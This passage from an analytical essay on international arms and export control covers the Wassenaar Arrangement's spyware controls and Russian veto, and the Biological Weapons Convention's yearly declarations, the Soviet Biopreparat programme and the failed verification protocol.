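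American concern has meanwhile shifted towards conduct that the pledge never covered. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, a 2025 study by Pusztaszeri and Harding, treats espionage as one Chinese strength and the preparation of access for a future conflict as another. Hackers have gained hidden access to American critical infrastructure, which they could sabotage or threaten to sabotage. Concealed access to a power company's controls, held in reserve for a war over Taiwan, gives no business a competitive advantage, so it does not break the pledge. Bejtlich noticed this gap in 2015.

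## The Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use exports

The Wassenaar Arrangement deals partly with who may buy hacking tools, whereas the 2015 pledge dealt with how governments use them. The arrangement also covers tanks, lasers and aircraft engines. Its members have revised their shared lists of controlled goods and technologies nearly every year since 1996, but under the rule of national discretion, none has to refuse a particular buyer.

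### From COCOM to Wassenaar

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Its members could veto one another's exports, a power that Wassenaar's members lack, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group. COCOM lost its purpose when the Cold War ended. Its 17 members agreed in November 1993 to close it, and it ceased to exist in March 1994. The members kept using its control lists in their national laws while they negotiated a replacement.

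According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's official history, the negotiators admitted Russia in September 1995, three months before they settled the agreement in Wassenaar. Russia, COCOM's main target, therefore had a say in the rules of COCOM's successor. The opening meeting in April 1996 broke off because the participants could not agree on everything, and they finished the founding document in July. Nine countries, including India and South Africa, have since joined the 33 founders, but China has never been a member.

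The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding document, the *Initial Elements* (1996), commits members to openness and "greater responsibility" in exports to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of weapons, a phrase it does not define. It also rules out directing the Arrangement against any state or group of states. Members make every decision by consensus, including whether to admit new members or change the control lists.

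The Arrangement defines the items it covers far more exactly than its aims. For the six-monthly reports on arms deliveries, a battle tank is an armoured vehicle that weighs at least 16.5 tonnes and carries a gun of at least 75 millimetres. Two governments that disagree about whether a vehicle counts as a tank can therefore weigh it and measure the gun. In 2002 the members lowered the threshold for warships from 750 tonnes to 150, which brought many patrol boats into the reports.

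### What happens when a member refuses a sale

Suppose a Norwegian company wants to sell an infrared camera to a buyer in a country outside the Arrangement. The camera is on the sensitive part of the dual-use list, and the Norwegian government refuses a licence on 1 March. Norway should tell all the other members within 30 days, and must do so within 60 days, by 30 April.

The buyer then tries a Portuguese company. Portuguese officials know about the refusal and can ask Norway for details through diplomatic channels, but they can still approve the sale. If they approve it on 1 June, they have until 31 July to inform the other members, when the camera may already have arrived. They have to report the sale only if it is approved within three years of the original refusal and the transaction is "essentially identical". The founding document does not define that phrase either, so a sale of a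 different model or a larger order might not have to be reported.

The warning is weaker for less sensitive goods. Members report those refusals twice a year, as totals. The suggested contents are the destination, the type of item, the number of licences and units, and the reason for refusal. They don't include the buyer's name, so a Portuguese official would struggle to recognise the same customer.

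The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, another Washington group, says the missing element is a "no undercut" rule, which COCOM had. Without it, a government that refuses a sale on security grounds may hand the business to a competitor, so each member has less reason to refuse if it expects the others to sell.

The notices may still lead some governments to refuse sales. An official who knows that 41 other governments will hear about an approval may think harder before signing it. But the members keep everything they exchange confidential, so the public does not learn which sales a warning prevented or which went ahead despite one.

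The reporting rules have two further gaps. Members report a refusal only if the reasons for it are relevant to the Arrangement's purposes, which concern security and terrorism. A government that refuses to sell spyware because the buyer tortures dissidents could argue that it has nothing to report. The rules also cover only exports to non-members. Russia and Ukraine are both members, so other members need not use this system to report that they refused a sale to Russia or delivered arms to Ukraine.

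The Arrangement leaves so much to national discretion that it is hard for a member to break the rules on licensing. A government that controls the listed goods and files its reports complies with the text even if it approves every application. Near-perfect compliance would therefore be very weak evidence that the Arrangement restrains anyone.

### Defining "intrusion software"

After the Arab Spring of 2011, journalists reported that Western companies had supplied surveillance tools to governments in the region accused of serious human rights violations. In *Export Controls and Spyware*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Bromley and Maletta (2025) trace the demand for new controls to those reports. In December 2013, the Wassenaar members expanded the dual-use list to include equipment that monitors traffic across internet networks and the systems behind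 what they called "intrusion software".

They targeted commercial spyware, which police forces and intelligence agencies buy to take over a suspect's phone or computer. *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements*, by Privacy International, a campaign group that wanted controls, gives "state trojans" and "lawful malware" as popular names for it. People involved in the negotiations told the law website Just Security that they did not want to control exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of software flaws and are often used by researchers for legitimate work.

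The drafters had to turn that aim into a technical description. This is difficult because, as Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* explains, the wording must be broad enough to cover a product and its variants but detailed enough to exclude everything else.

The participating states defined intrusion software as software designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective measures. The software must also either extract or change data, or alter the normal path of a program so that the device carries out instructions from outside. The states exempted a few kinds of product by name, such as debuggers (tools for finding errors in a program) and software for tracking lost devices.

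The members then controlled the systems that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, along with the technical knowledge needed to develop it. They left the software itself uncontrolled, apparently so that researchers could exchange samples of malicious code without a licence.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's definition of intrusion software did not work because it confused a technique with one of its uses, according to Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*. The technique is changing the path of a running program, which antivirus products and operating systems do all the time. Microsoft's Detours library intercepts and redirects other programs, and engineers use it to fix security flaws in running software. BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by altering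 the operating system in the same way.

Controlling the tools but not the malicious code made matters worse. Researchers now share programs as well as samples. These programs automatically find flaws and generate exploits for them, which helps researchers decide which flaws to repair first. They fall under the controls because the members had agreed to control programs that generate intrusion software.

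Bratus and colleagues proposed defining the target of the controls by what surveillance must do, which is send data out of a device without informed permission from the person who created the data or runs the device. This definition would have exempted Detours and BlackICE. It would probably have left some hard cases, because a security tester with a client's permission and a spy without it can use the same program to copy the same files.

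The 2015 pledge depended on an intruder's purpose, which investigators could rarely establish. The Wassenaar members' 2013 definition, by contrast, used a test that an engineer could apply by examining the code. Outsiders could often tell whether a product fell under the definition, but it covered too many products because attackers and defenders write much of the same code. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) studied the debate and found similar ambiguity in attempts to define cyber weapons generally. They also found parallels with earlier disputes, including the one over encryption in the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition and investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann for exporting it.

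### The American draft and the 2017 rewording

In May 2015, the US Bureau of Industry and Security published its draft rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. The bureau stated that the new entries covered penetration-testing products, which companies use to attack their own networks and find weaknesses. The entries also covered proprietary research on vulnerabilities. Exporters would need a licence for every destination except Canada. The bureau would normally refuse a licence for any product that supported a rootkit, which hides an intruder's presence, or a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

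The bureau expected to soften the rule by issuing broad licences to some customers. But it acknowledged that it did not know what the effects would be and asked companies whether the rule would harm their legitimate research.

The bureau received almost 300 comments. Martin and Willis (2015), from Google's legal and security staff, described the burden most concretely. They wrote that the company might have to request thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, because its engineers discuss flaws across borders by email, in bug reports and sometimes in person. Google had also paid more than $4 million to outside researchers, many of them abroad, for finding flaws. The bureau had said that information about a vulnerability would not need a licence. Martin and Willis thought it sometimes would, and wanted a standing exception for anyone who reports a bug to the company that can fix it.

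They also argued that the US government could not fix the scope of the controls alone and had to get the text changed at the Wassenaar meeting that December. The government came to largely the same view. According to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), it decided against amending its draft and returned to the Arrangement to renegotiate in 2016 and 2017. The members published the new wording in December 2017, two years later than Google had hoped. A national exception would have helped researchers in the United States, but their colleagues abroad would still have faced their own governments' versions of the 2013 text.

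The table applies both versions to some typical items.

| Item | 2013 text | 2017 text |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code on a victim's phone | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| Server software with which police operate that code | Controlled | Controlled |
| Penetration-testing product | Controlled, by the American reading | Controlled if it commands and controls intrusion software |
| Unpublished technical details of a flaw, sent to the manufacturer for repair | Disputed | Exempt as "vulnerability disclosure" |
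| Attack methods shared among engineers responding to a break-in | Probably controlled | Exempt as "cyber incident response" |
| Program that only delivers basic updates | Possibly controlled | Exempt |

Security researchers welcomed the change. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) credits Katie Moussouris, a specialist in reporting software flaws, with helping to make the Arrangement work better for researchers. The members kept their original definition of intrusion software and exempted particular activities from the controls. This was easier than finding a technical difference between attack and defence, and it let the members judge purpose in a way they could manage.

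The United States took nearly four more years to publish a rule based on the new text. It then postponed the start to 7 March 2022, according to a notice from the freight company Mohawk Global, *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March* (2022). The rule created a licence exception that allows most exports of these products without a separate application. The exception does not cover embargoed countries or most government customers in countries that Washington considers a security or proliferation concern. It also does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the product on a computer system without authorisation from its owner or operator.

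That last condition achieves much of what the 2013 definition was meant to achieve. It distinguishes a penetration tester, who has the client's permission, from a police force that infects a journalist's phone without the journalist's permission. It resembles the permission test that Bratus and colleagues suggested in 2014, but it applies to how the customer uses a product rather than how the product is designed. The words "knows or has reason to know" are stricter than "knowingly" in the 2015 pledge, since a company cannot escape liability by avoiding awkward questions. They are also part of national law, so a prosecutor can enforce them.

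The American rule came more than eight years after the members' decision, even though the founding document required members to control every item on the lists. American encryption rules already covered many of the products, but the United States had no control that matched the new entries. The Arrangement has no penalties, so the United States faced none under it. In this case the delay did some good, because prompt compliance would have put a bad definition into American law.

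### Italy and Hacking Team

European governments applied the 2013 text much sooner, but Italy's treatment of one company shows how much the agreed wording left undecided. Hacking Team, based in Milan, sold spyware that could read everything on a device and switch on its camera. Privacy International's *Hacking Team's Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities* reports that the group wrote to the Italian government in March 2014 with evidence that Sudan, Saudi Arabia and Egypt were using the product. Italy responded with a "catch-all" order, which requires licences for goods that aren't on any list, so Hacking Team had to apply for permission for each sale.

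The company complained to friends in the government and the security services that this could destroy it. In January 2015 the Wassenaar entries took effect across the European Union. Three months later, the Italian ministry gave Hacking Team a global licence, which let it export without asking permission each time as long as it reported the destinations. Help Net Security's *Hacking Team's global export license revoked* lists the 46 countries covered, including Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Egypt, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan.

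So the company faced looser supervision after its product went on the international list than before. The list required Italy to have a licensing system for spyware, and a global licence met that requirement. The Wassenaar text did not require Italy to review each sale or consider how the customer treated its opponents.

In July 2015 a hacker published the company's internal files, including its customer list. Privacy International wrote to the ministry again but received no answer, and the ministry did not revoke the licence until the spring of 2016. It gave no public reason, but many people linked the decision to anger in Italy over the death of Giulio Regeni, an Italian student who had been tortured and killed in Cairo. The company still needed no licence for sales within the EU. Its spokesman told reporters that he still expected approvals for sales outside the EU (*Italy's Hacking Team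 has license to sell abroad curbed*, 2016).

Italy went from individual licences to a global one and back within about two years, while the international text stayed the same. The changes followed lobbying, new European rules and possibly a murder. Sudan is the clearest case of Hacking Team giving up a customer. The company cancelled its contract there under pressure from United Nations investigators, who had started asking questions while monitoring the binding arms embargo on Darfur.

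Other European governments interpreted their obligations in their own ways. Access Now, a digital rights group, quotes the Gulf specialist Helle Lykke Nielsen, who thought Denmark's licensing gave more weight to Danish prosperity and security than to human rights abroad. Amnesty International (2018) complained that EU members interpreted the same obligations differently and asked for criteria that all of them would have to apply.

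### Did sales of spyware fall?

Researchers can't measure a fall in sales, because no count exists from before the controls. Companies needed no licence for most of these products until the members listed them. Researchers have only a partial record of licences since then.

A group of European journalists collected the best early figures. The Correspondent's *How European spy technology falls into the wrong hands* reports that EU governments approved at least 317 exports of surveillance technology in about three years and refused 14 applications, or about 4 per cent. The figures came from 17 national authorities, so the true totals were probably higher. Nearly a third of the licences were for countries that Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, classed as "not free".

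The controls may have had some effect despite the low refusal rate. Companies that expect a refusal may not apply, and some may have dropped their worst customers before the data were collected. But this doesn't easily explain about a hundred approvals for exports to "not free" countries. If the controls were meant to keep these tools from repressive governments, those approvals suggest that national authorities often had other priorities.

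The EU tightened its rules in 2021, partly to deal with this problem, and required more public reporting. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked all 27 members for their licensing records. About half replied, and at least six of them had licensed surveillance tools for about two dozen governments with records of persecuting dissidents, according to Quartz (2026). Bulgaria, for example, licensed exports to Azerbaijan in 2022. Human Rights Watch criticizes the European Commission for interpreting the reporting duty so narrowly that readers cannot tell from its published figures whether the regulation works.

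The industry is still large. Bromley and Maletta identified 188 companies in 31 countries making spyware or other surveillance tools in August 2025, just over half of them in Europe. They nevertheless conclude that export controls and sanctions have achieved "significant results". Licensing creates a record of who sells what to whom, lets governments stop sales or attach conditions, and gives prosecutors grounds to charge companies. The study does not estimate how much spyware these measures have kept off the market.

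Even if someone could show a fall, the Wassenaar entries would be only one possible cause. The United States has imposed sanctions on spyware makers, and in 2024 an American judge held NSO Group, an Israeli company, liable for hacking 1,400 WhatsApp users. Israel is not a member of the Arrangement. In newer initiatives outside the Arrangement, forty-three states have also promised to use export controls against spyware that might enable human rights violations. One of these is the Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in 2024. In a guide for supporters of the Process, SIPRI (2026) recommends sharing and publishing licensing decisions. Wassenaar's confidentiality prevents its members from sharing or publishing one another's reports.

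The public evidence therefore gives no reason to think the 2013 controls caused sales to fall. It does show that sales to repressive governments continued with official approval.

### Russia's veto

The consensus rule caused delay even when the members broadly agreed, as the four years between the two definitions show. It became a more serious problem after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Most other members now wanted to keep technology away from Russia, but Russia could block any addition to the list. The founding document provides for admitting members but not for expelling them, and adding an expulsion procedure would need Russia's consent.

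In January 2024, American and European officials discussed whether to exclude Russia or carry on without it. WorldECR (2024), a trade publication, summarised the Center for Strategic and International Studies' analysis of what such a "Wassenaar minus one" might look like. The Center also criticised the Arrangement for holding only one plenary a year, which would slow it down even without a hostile member.

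Governments wrote proposals that Russia had blocked into their own laws, without forming a formal breakaway group to replace the Arrangement. Safekipedia's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a simplified encyclopaedia entry, mentions Spanish controls on advanced quantum computers, Dutch controls on chipmaking equipment and American controls on certain lasers and AI chips (the last now also part of bargaining between Washington and Beijing). Britain and Canada had adopted their own versions by mid-2024, and others followed.

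This was awkward for the EU, whose single dual-use list normally follows the international ones. While the EU list went unchanged, only some member states added national controls, so an exporter could face different rules in different EU countries. Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024) reports that EU ministers promised to look for a way to add controls that most Wassenaar members had agreed to but Russia had blocked. Valdis Dombrovskis, then the EU's trade commissioner, wanted "one set of uniform EU controls".

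The Commission added new entries on emerging technologies to the EU list on 8 September 2025. This was the first time since the invasion that it had done so without international consensus, according to Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade*.

National discretion made this possible. Discretion and the veto are the two features that most weaken the Arrangement, but they partly cancel each other out. The rule that let Italy give Hacking Team a global licence also lets any member control more than the list requires, so members can still restrict an item under national law when a veto keeps it off the shared list. If the lists had been binding and exhaustive, Russia could have kept quantum computers uncontrolled in 41 other countries.

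The workaround still has drawbacks. It took more than three years to reach the EU's common list. Members that don't join in, as a matter of policy or for lack of staff, can keep selling what their neighbours restrict. They don't have to explain themselves, because the item isn't on the Wassenaar list, and they don't have to notify anyone when they approve a sale that another member refused.

### What the lists are good for

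The Arrangement still works in part. At the December 2025 plenary in Vienna, members updated the entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and ceramic composites, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. The Japanese chair reported these changes in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) without mentioning any blocked proposals. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, which reviews the same year, describes the small updates and the Russian veto, and notes that no state made a serious effort to dismantle the existing export-control groups. The next plenary is due in Vienna in December 2026.

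Russia evidently allows technical maintenance and blocks what it considers important. That is a poor record for a body that is supposed to keep up with new technology, but the maintenance has some value because many thousands of exporters and customs officers need to know what counts as a controlled laser. If each government wrote its own definition, a company with factories in five countries would have to classify the same laser five times.

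The entries pass into national law almost unchanged. For example, equipment that operates intrusion software is entry 4.A.5 on the Wassenaar list and 4A005 in American law. Helder, in *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*, explains that the EU's September 2025 revision drew on the Wassenaar Arrangement and three similar groups, which cover missiles, nuclear goods, and chemical and biological items. Many countries outside the Arrangement also copy its lists, and its members brief them on the changes.

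This common vocabulary also helps people hold governments to account. Human Rights Watch could ask 27 governments about the same kinds of product because European law already defined them, and the answers were comparable enough to show that Bulgaria had licensed "intrusion software" for Azerbaijan. The Arrangement did not prevent the sale, but it provided a shared legal category for such sales, which had not existed before 2013.

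Governments still share a vocabulary despite the loss of consensus, because the controls they adopted separately after 2022 began as common draft proposals that experts had discussed within the Arrangement. If these governments stop bringing new proposals to a forum where Russia can veto them, they will need to agree on wording elsewhere, or their definitions will gradually diverge.

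## Yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention

Unlike the Wassenaar Arrangement, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a binding treaty, and it bans a whole class of weapons without listing particular germs or machines. Its 189 members have never agreed on how to check whether a member is cheating. The members' yearly declarations are a pledge attached to the treaty.

### A ban without inspectors

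Under Article I, members may never "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" germs or toxins of a type or in a quantity that peaceful work cannot justify. A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine, and the Convention sets no amount at which the stock becomes illegal. Judging by purpose lets the ban cover germs that nobody has yet discovered or made. But, as with the 2015 hacking pledge, proving a breach usually requires showing what the owner intended.

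Richard Nixon had renounced the American biological arsenal in November 1969, before the treaty existed. His advisers thought such weapons unreliable and of little use to a country with nuclear ones, so the US government saw little danger in a ban it could not verify. The Soviet Union refused inspections on its soil. Britain's first draft would have had the UN Secretary-General investigate any alleged use, but the negotiators dropped that clause. The United States then complied with a ban on weapons it had already given up, so evidence of the treaty's effect has to come mainly from other countries.

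A member that suspects another can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the Security Council under Article VI. The Soviet Union could veto any action by the Council, as Russia can now. Unlike the treaty on chemical weapons, the Convention has no international organisation to carry it out (BWC Implementation Support Unit, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, 2025). The Convention's Implementation Support Unit, an office within the UN's disarmament branch in Geneva, dates only from 2006. At their last review conference, in 2022, the members raised its staff from three to four.

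### How the declarations began and what they cover

By 1986 the United States and the Soviet Union had been arguing for six years about an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk, and the Convention offered no way to settle the dispute. At that year's review conference, members decided to exchange four kinds of information to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". Experts from 39 countries worked out the details the following spring, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022). The first reports were due in October 1987, and later ones by 15 April each year. Under the 1986 decision, members "are to implement" the exchange, but they still disagree about whether those words require them to file reports or only encourage them to.

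In 1991 the members added forms on legislation, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants, and extended the laboratory form to cover national defence programmes. In 2011 they dropped Form D, which covered contacts between scientists.

| Form | What a state reports | What it need not report |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Laboratories with the highest level of containment: name, location and general line of work | Its stocks of germs |
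| A, part 2 | Biological defence programmes: aims, funding, main sites and staff | Detailed results |
| B | Outbreaks of disease that depart from the normal pattern | Outbreaks it considers normal |
| C | How it encourages scientists to publish | The unpublished research itself |
| E | Laws and regulations against biological weapons | Whether anyone enforces them |
| F | Offensive and defensive programmes since 1946 | Documents that would prove the account |
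| G | Plants that make vaccines for people | Plants that make vaccines for animals |

A cover sheet lets a government tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" for each form. Some states have proposed filling gaps in what the forms cover. Russia wants to add animal vaccine plants and create a new form for military biomedical work that a state carries out in other countries.

### Who files and who reads

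Participation started low and fell for several years around the turn of the century. Most of the figures below come from *Confidence-Building Measures under the Biological Weapons Convention*, a briefing by the head of the support unit (Feakes, 2023).

| Year of filing | Reports | Share of members |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 17 | 16% |
| 1991 | 43 | 36% |
| 1996 | 52 | 38% |
| 2003 | 35 | 23% |
| 2010 | 71 | 44% |
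| 2016 | 83 | 48% |
| 2021 | 94 | 51% |
| 2023 | 106 | 57% |
| 2024 | 113 | 60% |
| 2025 (to 12 September) | 108 | 57% |

The yearly totals rise after the first count because some states report late. Feakes had only 100 reports for 2023 when he gave his briefing that December, but CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) lists 106 for that year and 113 for 2024. It is one of the daily reports that Richard Guthrie, an independent specialist, writes from the Convention's meetings. The 2025 count comes from the support unit.

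Much of the recent rise probably comes from practical help by the unit, which now sends reminders, runs an online filing system and trains officials. In August 2025 its chief told delegates that it had held 55 training events since 2022, for 1,888 people from 145 member states. The number of members that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). Officials who struggle with the forms often lack staff, time or the legal power to demand information from other ministries. This supports the managerial school only as an account of why states fail to file.

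Most reports are not public. Governments released between 35 and 40 per cent of those they filed from 2017 to 2021, and 35 per cent of those submitted by August 2025. Other member states can read all of them, but few read them often. At a workshop in late 2024, the support unit polled about 60 of the officials who act as national contact points. Twenty-nine per cent said they never looked at another country's report, 30 per cent said they hardly ever did, and 7 per cent said they read them regularly.

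The reports were even harder to read until 2006, because the UN printed them all in a single volume, typically of more than 1,000 pages in a mixture of six languages, and delivered it to the members' diplomatic missions. The unit now keeps them in a searchable database with an optional translation tool, but it still has no mandate to analyse them or judge their accuracy.

### A complete form and a true one

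Feakes found that a few governments still used outdated forms or ones of their own design, and others sent a general statement with no forms. Some cover sheets did not match the forms attached to them. *BWC confidence-building measures*, the 2024 study, concludes that the declarations have not meaningfully increased confidence in compliance. It attributes this to low participation, doubts about their completeness and accuracy, and the lack of analysis.

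A reader can spot gaps and contradictions in a declaration, but to learn whether a well-completed one is true, someone has to compare it with the work in the laboratories. In September 2001 the New York Times did roughly that for the United States, which has filed every year. It reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment anyone could buy. American officials said that both projects were defensive and therefore legal. The government had left them out of its declarations, although the form on defence programmes is meant to disclose such work before others misread it.

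Feakes lists nine countries that filed declarations every year from 1987 to 2023. One is Russia, whose record includes the declarations the Soviet Union filed in its last five years, when it had the largest biological weapons programme in the world.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the Convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep the official texts. Within about two years of signing it, the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian maker of vaccines and drugs. Biopreparat did make some medicines, but it also ran institutes that worked alongside older army laboratories to turn plague, anthrax, smallpox and other diseases into weapons. Former officials later said that Soviet leaders never believed the Americans had really ended their own biological weapons programme.

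Starting in early April 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The authorities blamed meat from infected animals, and the KGB took away the hospital records. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city and asked Moscow for an explanation in 1980, but Moscow again blamed the meat. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented this explanation to audiences in the United States, and several American scientists found it plausible.

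Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes, which showed that the victims had breathed in the spores. In 1992 Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had thought the meat story credible, took a team to the city. They interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been during the day. On 2 April, most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military compound. Livestock had died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The team published the map in 1994, fifteen years after the deaths.

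Western governments learned about Biopreparat from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad. He defected in October 1989 during a trip to France and told British intelligence what his colleagues had been making. Kanatjan Alibekov, the organisation's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and became known there as Ken Alibek. He estimated that the whole programme had employed about 60,000 people and that one plant in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year of wartime production. Researchers cannot confirm all his figures, but other veterans of the programme have described much of the same system.

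The Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme when it filed its first declarations. States used the 1987 forms to report high-containment laboratories and those that specialised in permitted work. The forms included no question about weapons programmes, so the Soviet government could describe its institutes as places of peaceful research without having to deny that it had a weapons programme. The outbreak form would have been no harder to complete, since officials could again have blamed contaminated meat if there had been another outbreak like the one at Sverdlovsk.

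After Pasechnik's defection, Britain and the United States privately confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, who agreed to let their experts see four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Alibek later described how his staff had removed equipment and rehearsed cover stories. The visitors still saw test chambers and production capacity that made little sense for vaccines. At the Vector institute in Siberia, a scientist let slip that the institute was working with smallpox, which only one laboratory in Moscow and one in Atlanta were supposed to have. The experts left convinced they had seen a weapons programme, although their hosts admitted nothing.

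In May 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had led the Communist Party in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, admitted to a newspaper that military work had caused the outbreak. He had banned offensive work by decree that April. Later that year Russia filed the new form on past programmes and acknowledged an offensive programme that had run from 1946 to March 1992. By its own account, then, Moscow had broken the Convention for all 17 years since it came into force.

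The form was still incomplete. Russia stated that the Soviet Union had never stockpiled biological weapons, but Alibek described tonnes of stored plague, smallpox and anthrax. The United States has complained for years that Russia's declarations do not document what happened to the old programme's weapons and equipment. Since 2021 the State Department has also judged that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Moscow denies.

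### The reciprocal visits of the 1990s

Britain and the United States wanted more than Yeltsin's word or a declaration form, so in September 1992 they and Russia issued a joint statement in Moscow that set up a series of visits. Western experts could visit any non-military biological site in Russia at any time, with unrestricted access, and could take samples and interview staff. Once these visits had begun, Russian experts would have the same rights in Britain and the United States. The three governments would then work out rules for visits to military sites.

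Western teams visited several civilian plants in 1993 and early 1994. At Pokrov, east of Moscow, they found an animal vaccine factory with bunkers built to survive an attack and far more capacity than its business seemed to need. Even today, such a plant would not appear on the declaration form for vaccine makers, because the form covers only human vaccines.

The Russians made their return visits early in 1994 and chose commercial sites as well as government ones. They went to a former army germ factory in Indiana that the drug company Pfizer had bought after the Second World War, and reportedly treated the remains of the wartime plant as grounds for suspicion. American drug companies disliked having to open their plants to foreign officials to settle a dispute about Soviet weapons. They feared losing trade secrets, and the joint statement contained only a general promise that the governments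 would respect confidential information.

Military sites were a worse problem. The West most wanted to see the Russian army's laboratories at Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Sergiev Posad. Russia would discuss opening them only in return for equal access to Western military laboratories, including some outside Britain and the United States. Officials argued about the rules for another year or two, then stopped meeting, and no Western team ever entered the three sites under the agreement.

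Russia had an incentive to admit the first visitors because the visits were reciprocal, but the three governments had drafted their joint statement in a hurry and had not agreed on what would count as evidence of a breach or who would judge it. The Western side thought it was checking whether a known offender had stopped, while the Russian side behaved as though all three countries were under equal suspicion. Each visit gave Russia a reason to ask for another in return.

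### Why the verification protocol collapsed

Meanwhile, the Convention's members were trying to add verification to it. In 1991 they asked government experts whether verification was technically possible. Two years later the experts reported on 21 possible measures, from satellite images to on-site sampling. They thought no single measure would be enough, but that some would be useful in combination. Formal negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages.

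Under Tóth's draft, states would have had to declare their main defence programmes, high-containment laboratories and certain production plants. Each year, a new organisation would have sent small teams to declared sites chosen partly at random. A member with a specific suspicion could have asked for a clarification visit or, in serious cases, a full investigation.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the draft and that no rewording would change this. He argued that it would not catch cheats, since the equipment is dual-use and a government could easily do illegal work at a site it had not declared. A visit that found nothing might then create false confidence. He also thought that visits would expose the secrets of a world-leading American industry, as well as defence research that would show an enemy which diseases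 the country was unprepared for. The United States also worried that some members would use the protocol to attack the export controls that Western states apply to biological equipment.

The draft's supporters, including most of America's European allies, replied that nobody had promised certainty, but that regular visits would force a cheating government to maintain a convincing cover at every declared site and might give a frightened employee a chance to talk. They said the host could cover equipment, switch off screens and refuse particular requests, and that inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty already worked this way at commercial plants without ruining any business. Several delegations added that the United States, which now called the text too weak, had helped weaken it by pressing for fewer visits and narrower declarations.

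That last reply is central because the two main American objections conflicted. Letting a host hide more from visitors protects its secrets but also reduces what the visitors can find. Any text that protected secrets well enough to meet the first objection would therefore have strengthened the second, that visits would find too little.

The Soviet case partly supports each side. Moscow kept its worst secrets in military laboratories that Western experts never entered, and it would surely have restricted access to them under the protocol too. But the 1991 visits strengthened experts' suspicions, even though Alibek's staff had prepared for the visits. An inspectorate might have produced similar informed suspicions about other countries. These would have fallen well short of verification, and their value would have depended on governments acting on suspicions they could not prove.

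China, Iran, Pakistan and others also had serious objections to parts of the text, some of them about export controls, and the group could adopt it only by consensus. US opposition meant they never had to decide whether to block it. On the last day of the review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate. The meeting broke up in anger and resumed a year later, but the members never agreed on a final declaration.

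### What the declarations are good for

After 2001, the yearly forms were the only routine exchange of information left under the Convention. Feakes, who defends the forms, told delegates that they were no substitute for verification and that nobody should use them to assess compliance.

The country that files a declaration also benefits from it. To complete the forms, an official has to ask the health, agriculture, science and defence ministries what they are doing, and Guthrie observes that these ministries do not routinely discuss the Convention with each other. A government may discover a laboratory it had forgotten or a law it never passed. About half of the contact points polled in 2024 spent two weeks or more on their country's report, which is a burden for a small ministry but little work compared with hosting a team of inspectors.

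Yearly filing is also valuable because starting is hard. The support unit's chief said in August 2025 that the first report is the most difficult, and by then 63 countries had filed in each of the past six years. If the members ever agree on stricter reporting, these countries will already have the staff and contacts to do it. However, rising participation does not show that any country has given up a weapon.

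The forms also give members a baseline for questions. If a satellite photograph shows a fenced laboratory that a government has never listed, another member can ask about that specific building. If a government has listed a site with 40 staff and later recruits 400, other members can compare the two figures. The best example is Russia's 1992 form, which other governments can cite as a signed Russian statement that an offensive programme existed, even though it was incomplete. Without the form, they would have only defectors' stories and a president's remarks to a newspaper.

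Governments can also use a baseline in bad faith. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running a weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories, and complained that the two countries' declarations did not cover the work. It called a consultation under Article V, where most speakers were unconvinced, and then took a complaint to the Security Council under Article VI. Only China voted with Russia, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. American officials could point to public information about the laboratories, which study and contain natural diseases, but no neutral body was responsible for inspecting them.

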